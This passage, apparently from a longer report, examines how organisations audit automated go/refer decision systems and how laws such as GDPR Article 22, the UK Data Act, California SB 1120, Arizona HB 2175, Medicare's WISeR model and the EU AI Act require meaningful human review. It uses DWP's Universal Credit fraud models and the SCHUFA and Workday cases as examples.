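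*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists the usual workarounds for missing outcomes, such as filling them in from similar approved cases or predicting a related outcome that is available for everyone. All of them rest on assumptions that the records can't confirm. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is more cautious and works out what incomplete records can still show about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

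Another way to deal with missing outcomes is to train on reviewers' decisions, which exist for every case a reviewer has read. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes a simulation in which the outcome is known only if a person chooses to take the case further, as with calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Hiding the other outcomes made every model trained on outcomes worse but did not affect a model trained to predict the human decisions.

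But the model may already have influenced those decisions. Suppose a model gives high scores to 100 honest claims of a certain type. Reviewers who don't see the scores would refuse 10 of them, and reviewers who do see the scores refuse 30. Developers who retrain the model on the second set of decisions teach it that 30% of such claims are false. The next version will score them high again, and the records will seem to show that staff agree with it.

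### Auditing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to have people check some of the cases that the machine cleared.

1. Whenever the machine clears a case, software draws a random number and sends, say, one case in 50 to a reviewer. Staff who choose suspicious-looking files instead will find more errors but can't work out how common errors are.
2. The software mixes these files with the referred ones and hides the score on both, so that reviewers can't tell which are which.
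3. The reviewer decides each case on the full evidence, as if the machine had referred it.
4. The organisation works out what share of the audited clearances the reviewers would have stopped. This is its estimate of the rate of wrong clearances.
5. It breaks the results down by score and moves the threshold if necessary.

To illustrate the last step, suppose an organisation clears cases scoring below 2% because it would accept 50 extra reviews to catch one more bad case. It audits 1,000 cleared cases in each of three score ranges.

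| Score | Share of all cleared cases | Bad cases among 1,000 audited |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 80% | 2 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 15% | 9 |
| 1% to 2% | 5% | 40 |

In the top range, 4% of cleared cases are bad, twice what the organisation meant to tolerate, so it should lower the threshold to about 1% or recalibrate the scores. The overall rate doesn't reveal this problem, because only about 0.5% of all cleared cases are bad when weighted by the second column.

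A silent trial can give the same comparison before launch. The audit has to continue afterwards because the cases change.

Finding wrong refusals requires a different experiment, in which a lender approves a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise turn away. If 34% of them default, 200 such loans will produce about 68 defaults, and the lender has to decide whether the information is worth the losses. An agency that suspects fraud can investigate a refused claim further without paying it, though it may still not learn the truth.

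### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share p of the cleared cases is bad. The chance that n randomly chosen cleared cases are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n random audits find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the audits would find at least one error more than 95% of the time.

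An organisation that audits 300 files and finds no errors can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need to audit about 3,000 files without finding an error, which would take 250 hours at five minutes a file.

Even a very good system may not get through 3,000 audits without an error. In the worked example, 5 of the 8,915 cases are errors (0.056%), and an audit of 3,000 of those cases has about a 13% chance of missing all 5. If the audit finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/n, so the organisation would have needed about 4,700 or 6,300 audits to support the same claim. The organisation should also fix the number of audits in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes a system seem safer than it is.

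The rule counts only the errors that reviewers notice. Almost all cleared cases are good, and people miss the largest share of bad cases when bad cases are rare. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad cases they audit, 3,000 clean audits show only that the rate of bad cases is below about 0.14%. Mixing the audited files with referred ones should reduce the share they miss.

A good overall result is also weak evidence about small groups. If only 150 of the 3,000 audited cases come from applicants with short credit histories, the audit shows only that the rate for them is below 2%.

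### What to log

To make these comparisons, an organisation has to record each case's score, the threshold in force and the model version at the time. Without the threshold, nobody can later tell whether a case went to a reviewer because its score was high or because a manager had tightened the rule that month. The log should also mark which cases came from the random sample, because analysts cannot estimate the rate of wrong clearances if they mix these cases up with ordinary referrals.

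The log should record the reviewer's decision before and after seeing the score, how long the file was open, and the reason for any override. Time is the weakest evidence of these, since a file can be open while the reviewer is away, but a reviewer who closes most files within 20 seconds is probably not reading them. Reasons are most useful when they name a fact that developers can check and perhaps add to the model's inputs, such as "employer confirmed the income by phone", rather than just "professional judgement".

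### When the referral rate changes

Most organisations watch the referral rate because it is easy to calculate. It is useful for detecting a sudden fault, such as a data feed that starts sending every income as zero, but much less useful for detecting a change in the cases themselves. The table starts from the 10,000 cases of the first example and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Cases referred | Bad cases cleared |
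|---|---|---|
| None | 1,085 | 5 |
| Bad cases double, all of familiar kinds | 1,170 | 10 |
| The model flags 11% of good cases instead of 10% | 1,184 | 5 |
| 100 more bad cases, of a kind the model never flags | 1,075 | 105 |

Referrals rise by almost the same amount when fraud doubles as when specificity falls slightly. The new kind of fraud is by far the worst change for the organisation, but referrals fall slightly when it appears, and only the audit of cleared cases would reveal it.

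Override rates are ambiguous too. Suppose reviewers used to clear 90% of referred cases and now clear 80%. The referred cases may be worse than before, or the reviewers may have started to defer to the machine. The decisions reviewers recorded before they saw the score help to show which. If those first decisions haven't changed and only the final ones have, the reviewers are deferring more. If the first decisions have changed as well, the organisation can give reviewers some of last year's files again to see whether their standards have changed.

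### The Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system with a random check of this sort. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance to support them until their first payment. DWP has used machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

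The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP normally pays low-risk requests automatically (the "go") unless another fraud control flags them. It sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, states that the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. DWP has withheld the type of model, so it is unclear whether it is a neural network.

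DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, describes a check in which staff receive a random sample of low-risk requests in addition to those the model refers. Staff see no risk rating and are not told whether the model generated a referral. This protects the next round of training data from the model's influence better than most designs do.

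DWP publishes only one ratio from the exercise. Staff judged requests that the model flagged to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a control sample, which combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant equal numbers of each, the ratio could not exceed 2, because half of the control sample would be as fraudulent as the flagged group. Presumably DWP took the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample resemble requests in general.

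A ratio of 2.9 is better than chance, but it doesn't show how many honest people the model refers. If 5% of the control sample was fraudulent, about 15% of flagged requests were. If 1% was, the figure is about 3%. The assessment doesn't report the fraud rate for either group. It also gives no rate of wrong clearances, although low-risk requests are sampled partly to monitor these errors.

DWP may not have a reliable rate for the proportion of requests that are fraudulent. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), the department's top official, said that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure this. It inferred the level from wider statistics and put fraud on advances in 2024–25 at between £0 and £60 million.

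The letter also disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff declined. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, compared this with the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024–25. Each year's rejections equalled less than 0.2% of that number, and DWP did not say whether the savings exceed the cost of the tool. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that the small return raised questions about proportionality. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of the fraud. The direct savings are far too small to explain that fall, so most of it must have come from other controls or from deterrence, which nobody has measured.

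### Whom the model refers

The fairness assessment compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often staff then declined the referred requests. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff declined the request.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff declined a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
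| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

DWP considers the model to work well for a group when the two measures move in the same direction. It therefore accepted the results for couples and people with an illness, but promised to retrain the model because of the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals. The National Audit Office also concluded that the model over-refers both of these groups.

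DWP's test is poor. If the scores were calibrated for every group, referred requests would turn out to be fraudulent at roughly similar rates, however often each group was referred. Couples have the worst result in the table by that standard, because a referred couple was only about a quarter as likely to be declined as a referred single claimant. The model seems to overestimate couples' risk considerably, yet DWP called this a good outcome. The flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but far more of the non-UK nationals' honest requests were probably checked.

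All of this assumes that the staff's decisions are correct. If the model is biased against a group and staff share that bias, they will decline more of the group's requests and the model will look accurate.

DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. It argued mainly that a person always reviews the evidence and decides, and added that the median delay was one day for referred requests that staff approved. It also warned that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high referral rate doesn't mean that a group is more dishonest.

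Critics object to how little DWP has tested and how slowly it has published. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier analysis, from February 2024, had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project had obtained that analysis under freedom of information law. The 2025 assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few referred claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That description is fair for race and sex, although DWP could reduce the problem by surveying a sample of claimants.

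The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes how this watchdog for citizens' rights looked into possible discrimination by nationality in advances and sought assurances from DWP. The inquiry ended without action. DWP's figures for 2024–25 may soon be out of date, since it wrote to MPs in July 2026 about a new effectiveness assessment.

### Choosing claims for Targeted Case Review

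DWP is now testing machine learning on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims already in payment. According to the National Audit Office, staff reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025, which saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 a review. Here "go" means payments continue without a review.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in 2026 that DWP was trialling a model to help choose which claims to review. The department says its staff will always decide the outcome, and it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. So the model influences who has to prove their entitlement, but it can't stop anyone's benefit. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes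 from years earlier, or risk losing their payments.

Most reviews find nothing wrong. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that 21% of the more than one million reviews a year find a payment error. In the rest, at least 790,000 a year, the claimant had been paid correctly. The National Audit Office puts the share with errors at 20% for 2024–25, when DWP had expected 24%.

In the random sample that DWP checks for its annual fraud statistics, 24% of claims were incorrect. Taken at face value, the targeted reviews found errors less often than random selection would have. DWP says the two aren't comparable, because reviewers look for larger errors while the statistics include any error of 10p or more. That objection is reasonable, but the public still has no evidence that the targeting works. Counting only errors above, say, £50 a month in both groups would resolve much of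 the dispute.

These figures provide little evidence about the new model, because the only machine learning model DWP had in live service in October 2025 was the one for advances. The 20% is better read as a baseline for the new model to beat. Campaigners cite this low figure as evidence of needless stress, but it is equally a reason to want better selection of cases for review. A model that raised the share to 42% could find as many errors with half as many reviews.

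The Lab also fears that training the new tool on historical data will build old bias into it. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claims, of which 200 are incorrect. If DWP reviews 400 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, chosen at random within each, it will find about 80 errors in the first and 20 in the second. Developers who treat every unreviewed claim as correct will conclude that the first group is four times as risky, and their model will send even more of that group's claims for review. Training only on reviewed claims avoids that mistake here, but not if staff chose which claims to review for reasons that aren't recorded in the data.

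IBTimes UK reports that DWP will keep some of the selection criteria confidential so that people can't learn how to avoid a review. DWP could still publish results without revealing the criteria. It already checks a random sample of claims each year, chosen without a model. If it scored those claims with the trial model, it could count how many of the incorrect ones the model would have missed, without reviewing anyone else.

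## When the law accepts that a human decided

DWP defends both of its models partly by saying that staff always make the final decision. That claim can also determine which legal duties an organisation has. Under EU and UK data protection law, those duties depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision. Some American health insurance rules simply forbid software to deny treatment.

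### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

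According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the article applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The wording covers approvals as well as refusals, though few people contest an approval.

The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" after the software produces a low score, since the lender can then say that a person decided. A company that only calculates scores can argue, even more simply, that it never decides anything.

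### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used that defence. It uses statistical methods to estimate how likely people are to repay, and sells the resulting scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU).

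In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's interpretation and read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of lenders' practice, in which a score that is too low leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender usually could not explain the method because it had not calculated the score.

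In the law firm Michalsons' summary, the CJEU held that calculating the probability automatically is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

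### What "only one input" now has to mean

After SCHUFA, a company that calls its score "only one input" is making a factual claim about how much the score affects the outcome. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the involvement of bank staff did not change the result, because they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. A lender that clears high scores automatically and refers low ones to officers who refuse nearly everyone has much the same problem, because its go/refer design is close to go/no-go in practice.

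The CJEU took the "almost all cases" description from the Wiesbaden court without measuring anything itself, so another agency could argue that its customers behave differently. The CJEU also set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score.

A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether officers are using their own judgment. Suppose two lenders each refuse 98% of applicants with low scores. Officers at the first copy the score, while officers at the second read every file and usually find that the score was right. Each lender could test for this by hiding the score from officers on a random sample of files. If the refusal rate for low-scoring applicants falls from 98% to 60% at the first lender, the score was responsible for about 38 refusals in every 100 of those applications. If it falls only to 95% at the second, the officers would have reached nearly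 the same decisions without the score. Article 22 doesn't require this test, but the results would be much better evidence of whether officers make the decisions than a signed form for each refusal.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and has now replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person, such as credit scoring.

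The Act makes explicit that a token reviewer is not enough, but it also reduces the legal consequences of not having a real one. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, a British organisation has generally been free to make significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them, lets them respond, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An EU lender that can't show real human involvement may be breaking the law unless an exception applies. A British lender may only owe its customers these safeguards, so it has less to gain by pretending that a person decided.

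The definition also covers decisions in a person's favour. When DWP's system pays a low-risk advance and nobody looks at the request, that is probably a solely automated decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. Systems that only apply rules set by a person, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, fall outside the provisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. It is unclear how far that exclusion extends. Countrywide's CLUES also applied rules that people had written, but it used them to assess whether a borrower was an acceptable risk, which is very different from checking a card's type.

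Organisations do not always seem to meet the test. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft published with the guidance, cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for local government written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review can keep a decision from being solely automated, and it can also be a duty under data protection law. As with mortgages, review protects everyone when it happens before a refusal, but only those who ask when it happens on request.

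### California: software may not deny

Health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, a process called *prior authorisation*. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. Here the "go" is an approval and the "no-go" is a denial.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) regulates software in this process. Its first version would have required only that a licensed physician supervise AI tools. Under the much stricter final text, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's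 individual circumstances.

This is close to a go/refer design written into law, similar to HUD's rules, which forbid lenders to reject borrowers on the basis of a TOTAL score. But the section only implies that software may approve requests. It refers repeatedly elsewhere to decisions to "approve, modify, or deny", but its list of things that software may not do leaves out "approve". It also lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests, and requires a licensed clinician only to deny or modify them. However, an approval could count as a "determination of medical necessity", which only a clinician may make. The omission of "approve" from the ban is stronger evidence, since lawmakers who wanted a clinician to read every request could have included it.

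The ban on delay may also apply to go/refer systems, which approve some requests in seconds and queue the others, so some patients wait longer. The section does not define "delay", but it sets deadlines. Insurers normally have five business days after they receive the information they need, and no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. The most workable reading is that software may refer a request if a clinician then decides it by the deadline.

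Software also must not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". This rule plausibly forbids a system that applies a group average to a patient without considering that patient's own records. It can't sensibly forbid all learned models, since every neural network learns from a group of past patients.

### How California can check

When an insurer denies a request, its letter to the doctor must name the professional responsible, give that person's direct telephone number, and explain the clinical reasons and the criteria used. This makes it hard to deny a request without involving a clinician, and a doctor who calls can find out fairly quickly whether the person on the line knows the case.

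California's regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review its performance and outcomes. The Department of Managed Health Care, which oversees most of the state's health plans, checks compliance in its regular surveys. It can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the ban on denials by software and requires the insurers the department regulates to describe in writing how they use and oversee their tools. Neither the statute nor the guidance requires insurers to record how long a clinician spends on a file or how often clinicians reject the software's advice. A physician who confirms every proposed denial after a few seconds would violate the duty to review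 and consider the evidence, but the required paperwork might look the same as a careful physician's.

### Arizona: an individual review of each denial

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or a prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The bill does not mention artificial intelligence, but the director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

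According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version of the law would have banned using artificial intelligence to deny claims and made a denial without individual review an act of unprofessional conduct. The enacted law includes neither provision.

The final wording covers more than software, so a director who copies a recommendation from a nurse or an outside contractor also breaks the rule. But the director reviews a denial that another person or a program may already have proposed. The California text requires the clinician to make the determination, which at least implies starting from the patient's case. The experiments with radiologists suggest that this difference could matter, because people who see a wrong recommendation first often follow it.

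The word "solely" also creates the same weakness as in Article 22, because a director who glances at one page of the medical record before accepting the software's recommendation has not relied solely on the software. The requirement of independent judgement should rule this out, but an inspector can't tell from a log whether the director exercised any.

Workload may limit review more than the law's wording does. A director who spent all 2,000 working hours in a year reviewing 10,000 denials would have 12 minutes for each. This Arizona law sets no minimum review time. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, a separate law ended the requirement that the medical director sign written denials of prior authorisation by hand, though insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible. A signature would have been weak proof of review, but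 the doctor who requested the treatment would have seen it.

### WISeR: a clinician must confirm

On 1 January 2026, the federal government began a larger experiment in traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorisation for few services. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for selected treatments, including nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and some knee operations. The model covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

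The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), sets different requirements for different results.

| Result | Reason | What a clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional affirmation | The request meets Medicare's criteria | No separate confirmation |
| Non-affirmation | The request does not meet the criteria | Review the request and confirm that it fails them |
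| Dismissal | The contractor can't process the request, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid | Nothing, because there is no medical review |

An affirmation is the "go" and lasts 120 days. The rules do not bar software from issuing it alone, but only a clinician can issue a non-affirmation based on a medical assessment. After a non-affirmation, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

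The guide also allows a non-affirmation when a request contains "technical errors". On its own, that provision could let a contractor turn down a request over a missing document before any clinician has considered it. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* appears to prevent this, since it requires a medical review for every non-affirmation. A request can still be dismissed without medical review, so a patient may wait because of a paperwork problem.

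Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and send in the bill. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A clinician must assess every such claim, and the software can only advise.

WISeR also has a "go" for whole practices. A provider that submits at least 10 requests in an assessment period and has 90% of them affirmed can become exempt from review for a year or more. The contractor may recheck an exempt provider by requesting records for up to 10 claims a year, and can also use other reasonable methods. If it found no errors in 10 randomly chosen files, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the provider's error rate is below about 26%.

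### Paying the reviewer's employer for a no

When a WISeR contractor issues a non-affirmation, CMS estimates what Medicare would have spent on the treatment and pays the contractor a share. The contractor earns nothing for an affirmation. The clinician who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes therefore works for a company that makes money when the clinician confirms a denial.

CMS has several safeguards. The contractor loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it must pay for processing resubmissions. CMS audits determinations against Medicare's criteria and pays the contractor less if its work is inaccurate or late. It can also remove a contractor from the programme.

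Whether these safeguards are enough depends largely on how many doctors challenge a wrong answer. Suppose a contractor earns $100 for each non-affirmation that stands, and handling a resubmission costs it $20. If doctors get 60% of its wrong non-affirmations reversed on resubmission, the contractor still earns an average of $28 on each one, before any audit penalty. It would lose money on them only if the reversal rate exceeded 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why audits matter, since reversals penalize only the mistakes that someone contests.

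### What happened in the first months

Problems appeared within weeks. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent between January and March, challenging four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, an article for EFF, concludes from about 1,000 pages of records that the programme caused widespread delays and denials and led to reports of patient harm.

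Doctors in Washington state gave a similar account in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026). They complained of "blanket denials", long waits and extra administrative work. One, a urology resident, had seen several patients with overactive bladders denied a nerve stimulator.

EFF is campaigning against the programme, and the doctors lost time and money to it, so neither is a neutral source. The letters are stronger evidence because they come from the agency that designed the programme and hired the contractors. Even so, a pattern of denials doesn't show whether the software proposed bad denials, the clinicians failed to catch them, or the treatments fell outside Medicare's criteria. To find out whether the human check works, CMS would need to know how often clinicians reject a non-affirmation the software proposed, and how often they are right to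 do so.

Congress has not settled the programme's future. In June 2026 a House committee voted to bar its funding (National Law Review, *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?*, 2026). In July the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end the programme (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act: being able to say no

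Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

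These are duties to make disagreement possible. A screen with an "override" button, a training course on automation bias and a written policy that staff may use the button would do much to satisfy them, even if nobody ever pressed it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. A go/no-go system with a supervisor who monitors it and can stop it might comply, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to its decisions.

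The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

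### Workday and the defence that the employer decides

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, rejected applicants allege that Workday's AI tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday has argued that the laws they rely on don't apply to it because its customers do the hiring. SCHUFA made much the same argument, that lenders make the decisions.

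According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the idea that Workday was an "employment agency", since nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. But it allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

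On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed some claims against Workday and let others continue. The claims under California's employment discrimination law survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). That could make the law relevant to applicants outside California, and Workday must now face nationwide allegations (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Some disability claims can also proceed on the theory that the software used stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm FMG. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on age discrimination (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

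None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated or that it rejected anyone by itself. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything in their complaint were true. The judge has decided that the defence "the employer decides" does not defeat the agent claim at this stage, though the evidence may still support that defence.

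That evidence would have to show what employers did with the software's output. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and rejects the other 950 unread. The recruiter makes a real choice among the 50, but the 950 lose out because of the ranking, even if the software has no "reject" function and a recruiter sends the emails. The employer can truthfully say that it chose whom to hire, but it can't say that a person considered everyone it turned down.

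The ICO has found that many employers with automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. If employers do read low-ranked applications and sometimes hire those applicants, their records should show it, and those records would be Workday's best defence.

### What an inspector can verify

The rules ask different things of the person, and an inspector needs different evidence to check them.

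| Rule | What the person must do | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Decide without drawing strongly on the score | How often a low score leads to refusal |
| UK Act | Be meaningfully involved in the decision | The reviewer's authority, time and information |
| California | Determine medical necessity | The named clinician's licence and reasons |
| Arizona | Review each denial with independent judgement | The record of the responsible director |
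| WISeR | Review each non-affirmation and confirm it | CMS audits and successful appeals |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand and disregard the output | System design, instructions and training |

A ban on machine denials is the easiest rule to enforce against an organisation that has no reviewer. If an insurer in California can't name the clinician who denied a request, an inspector can find a violation without deciding what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ban also suits prior authorisation because a denial is usually worse for the patient than an approval.

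A reviewer who never disagrees makes an inspector's job harder. A licensed physician with full authority to overrule the software could confirm each proposed denial within 20 seconds and still leave a complete record of names, dates and reasons, especially if the software drafted the reasons. The SCHUFA approach is the most likely to expose this, because it is based on how closely outcomes follow the score, regardless of who signed the decision. But it may also catch a careful reviewer who agrees with a very accurate model.

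WISeR's audits avoid part of the problem by checking whether determinations meet Medicare's criteria. A wrong denial counts against the contractor whether the clinician ignored the file or read it carefully and made a mistake. This gives patients some protection even when the clinician's confirmation is a formality, provided the audits cover enough cases and are independent of the contractor.

How much disagreement to expect depends on the model. In the first worked example, only 9% of the flags are right, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would clear about 83% of the flagged cases, and confirming all of them would make no sense. If an insurer's software proposes denials that are right 97% of the time, a careful reviewer would reject about 6 in every 200. A reviewer who caught every wrong proposal would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding none to reject in 200 files, so unbroken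 agreement should at least be questioned. Targets like those reported for nH Predict would make such agreement even less informative.

An inspector could test a reviewer with invented cases in which the patient's file clearly justifies treatment but the proposed decision is a denial. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of such errors has about a 0.2% chance of missing five in a row, so five cases are enough to expose someone who approves whatever the software proposes. None of the rules in the table requires such a test.
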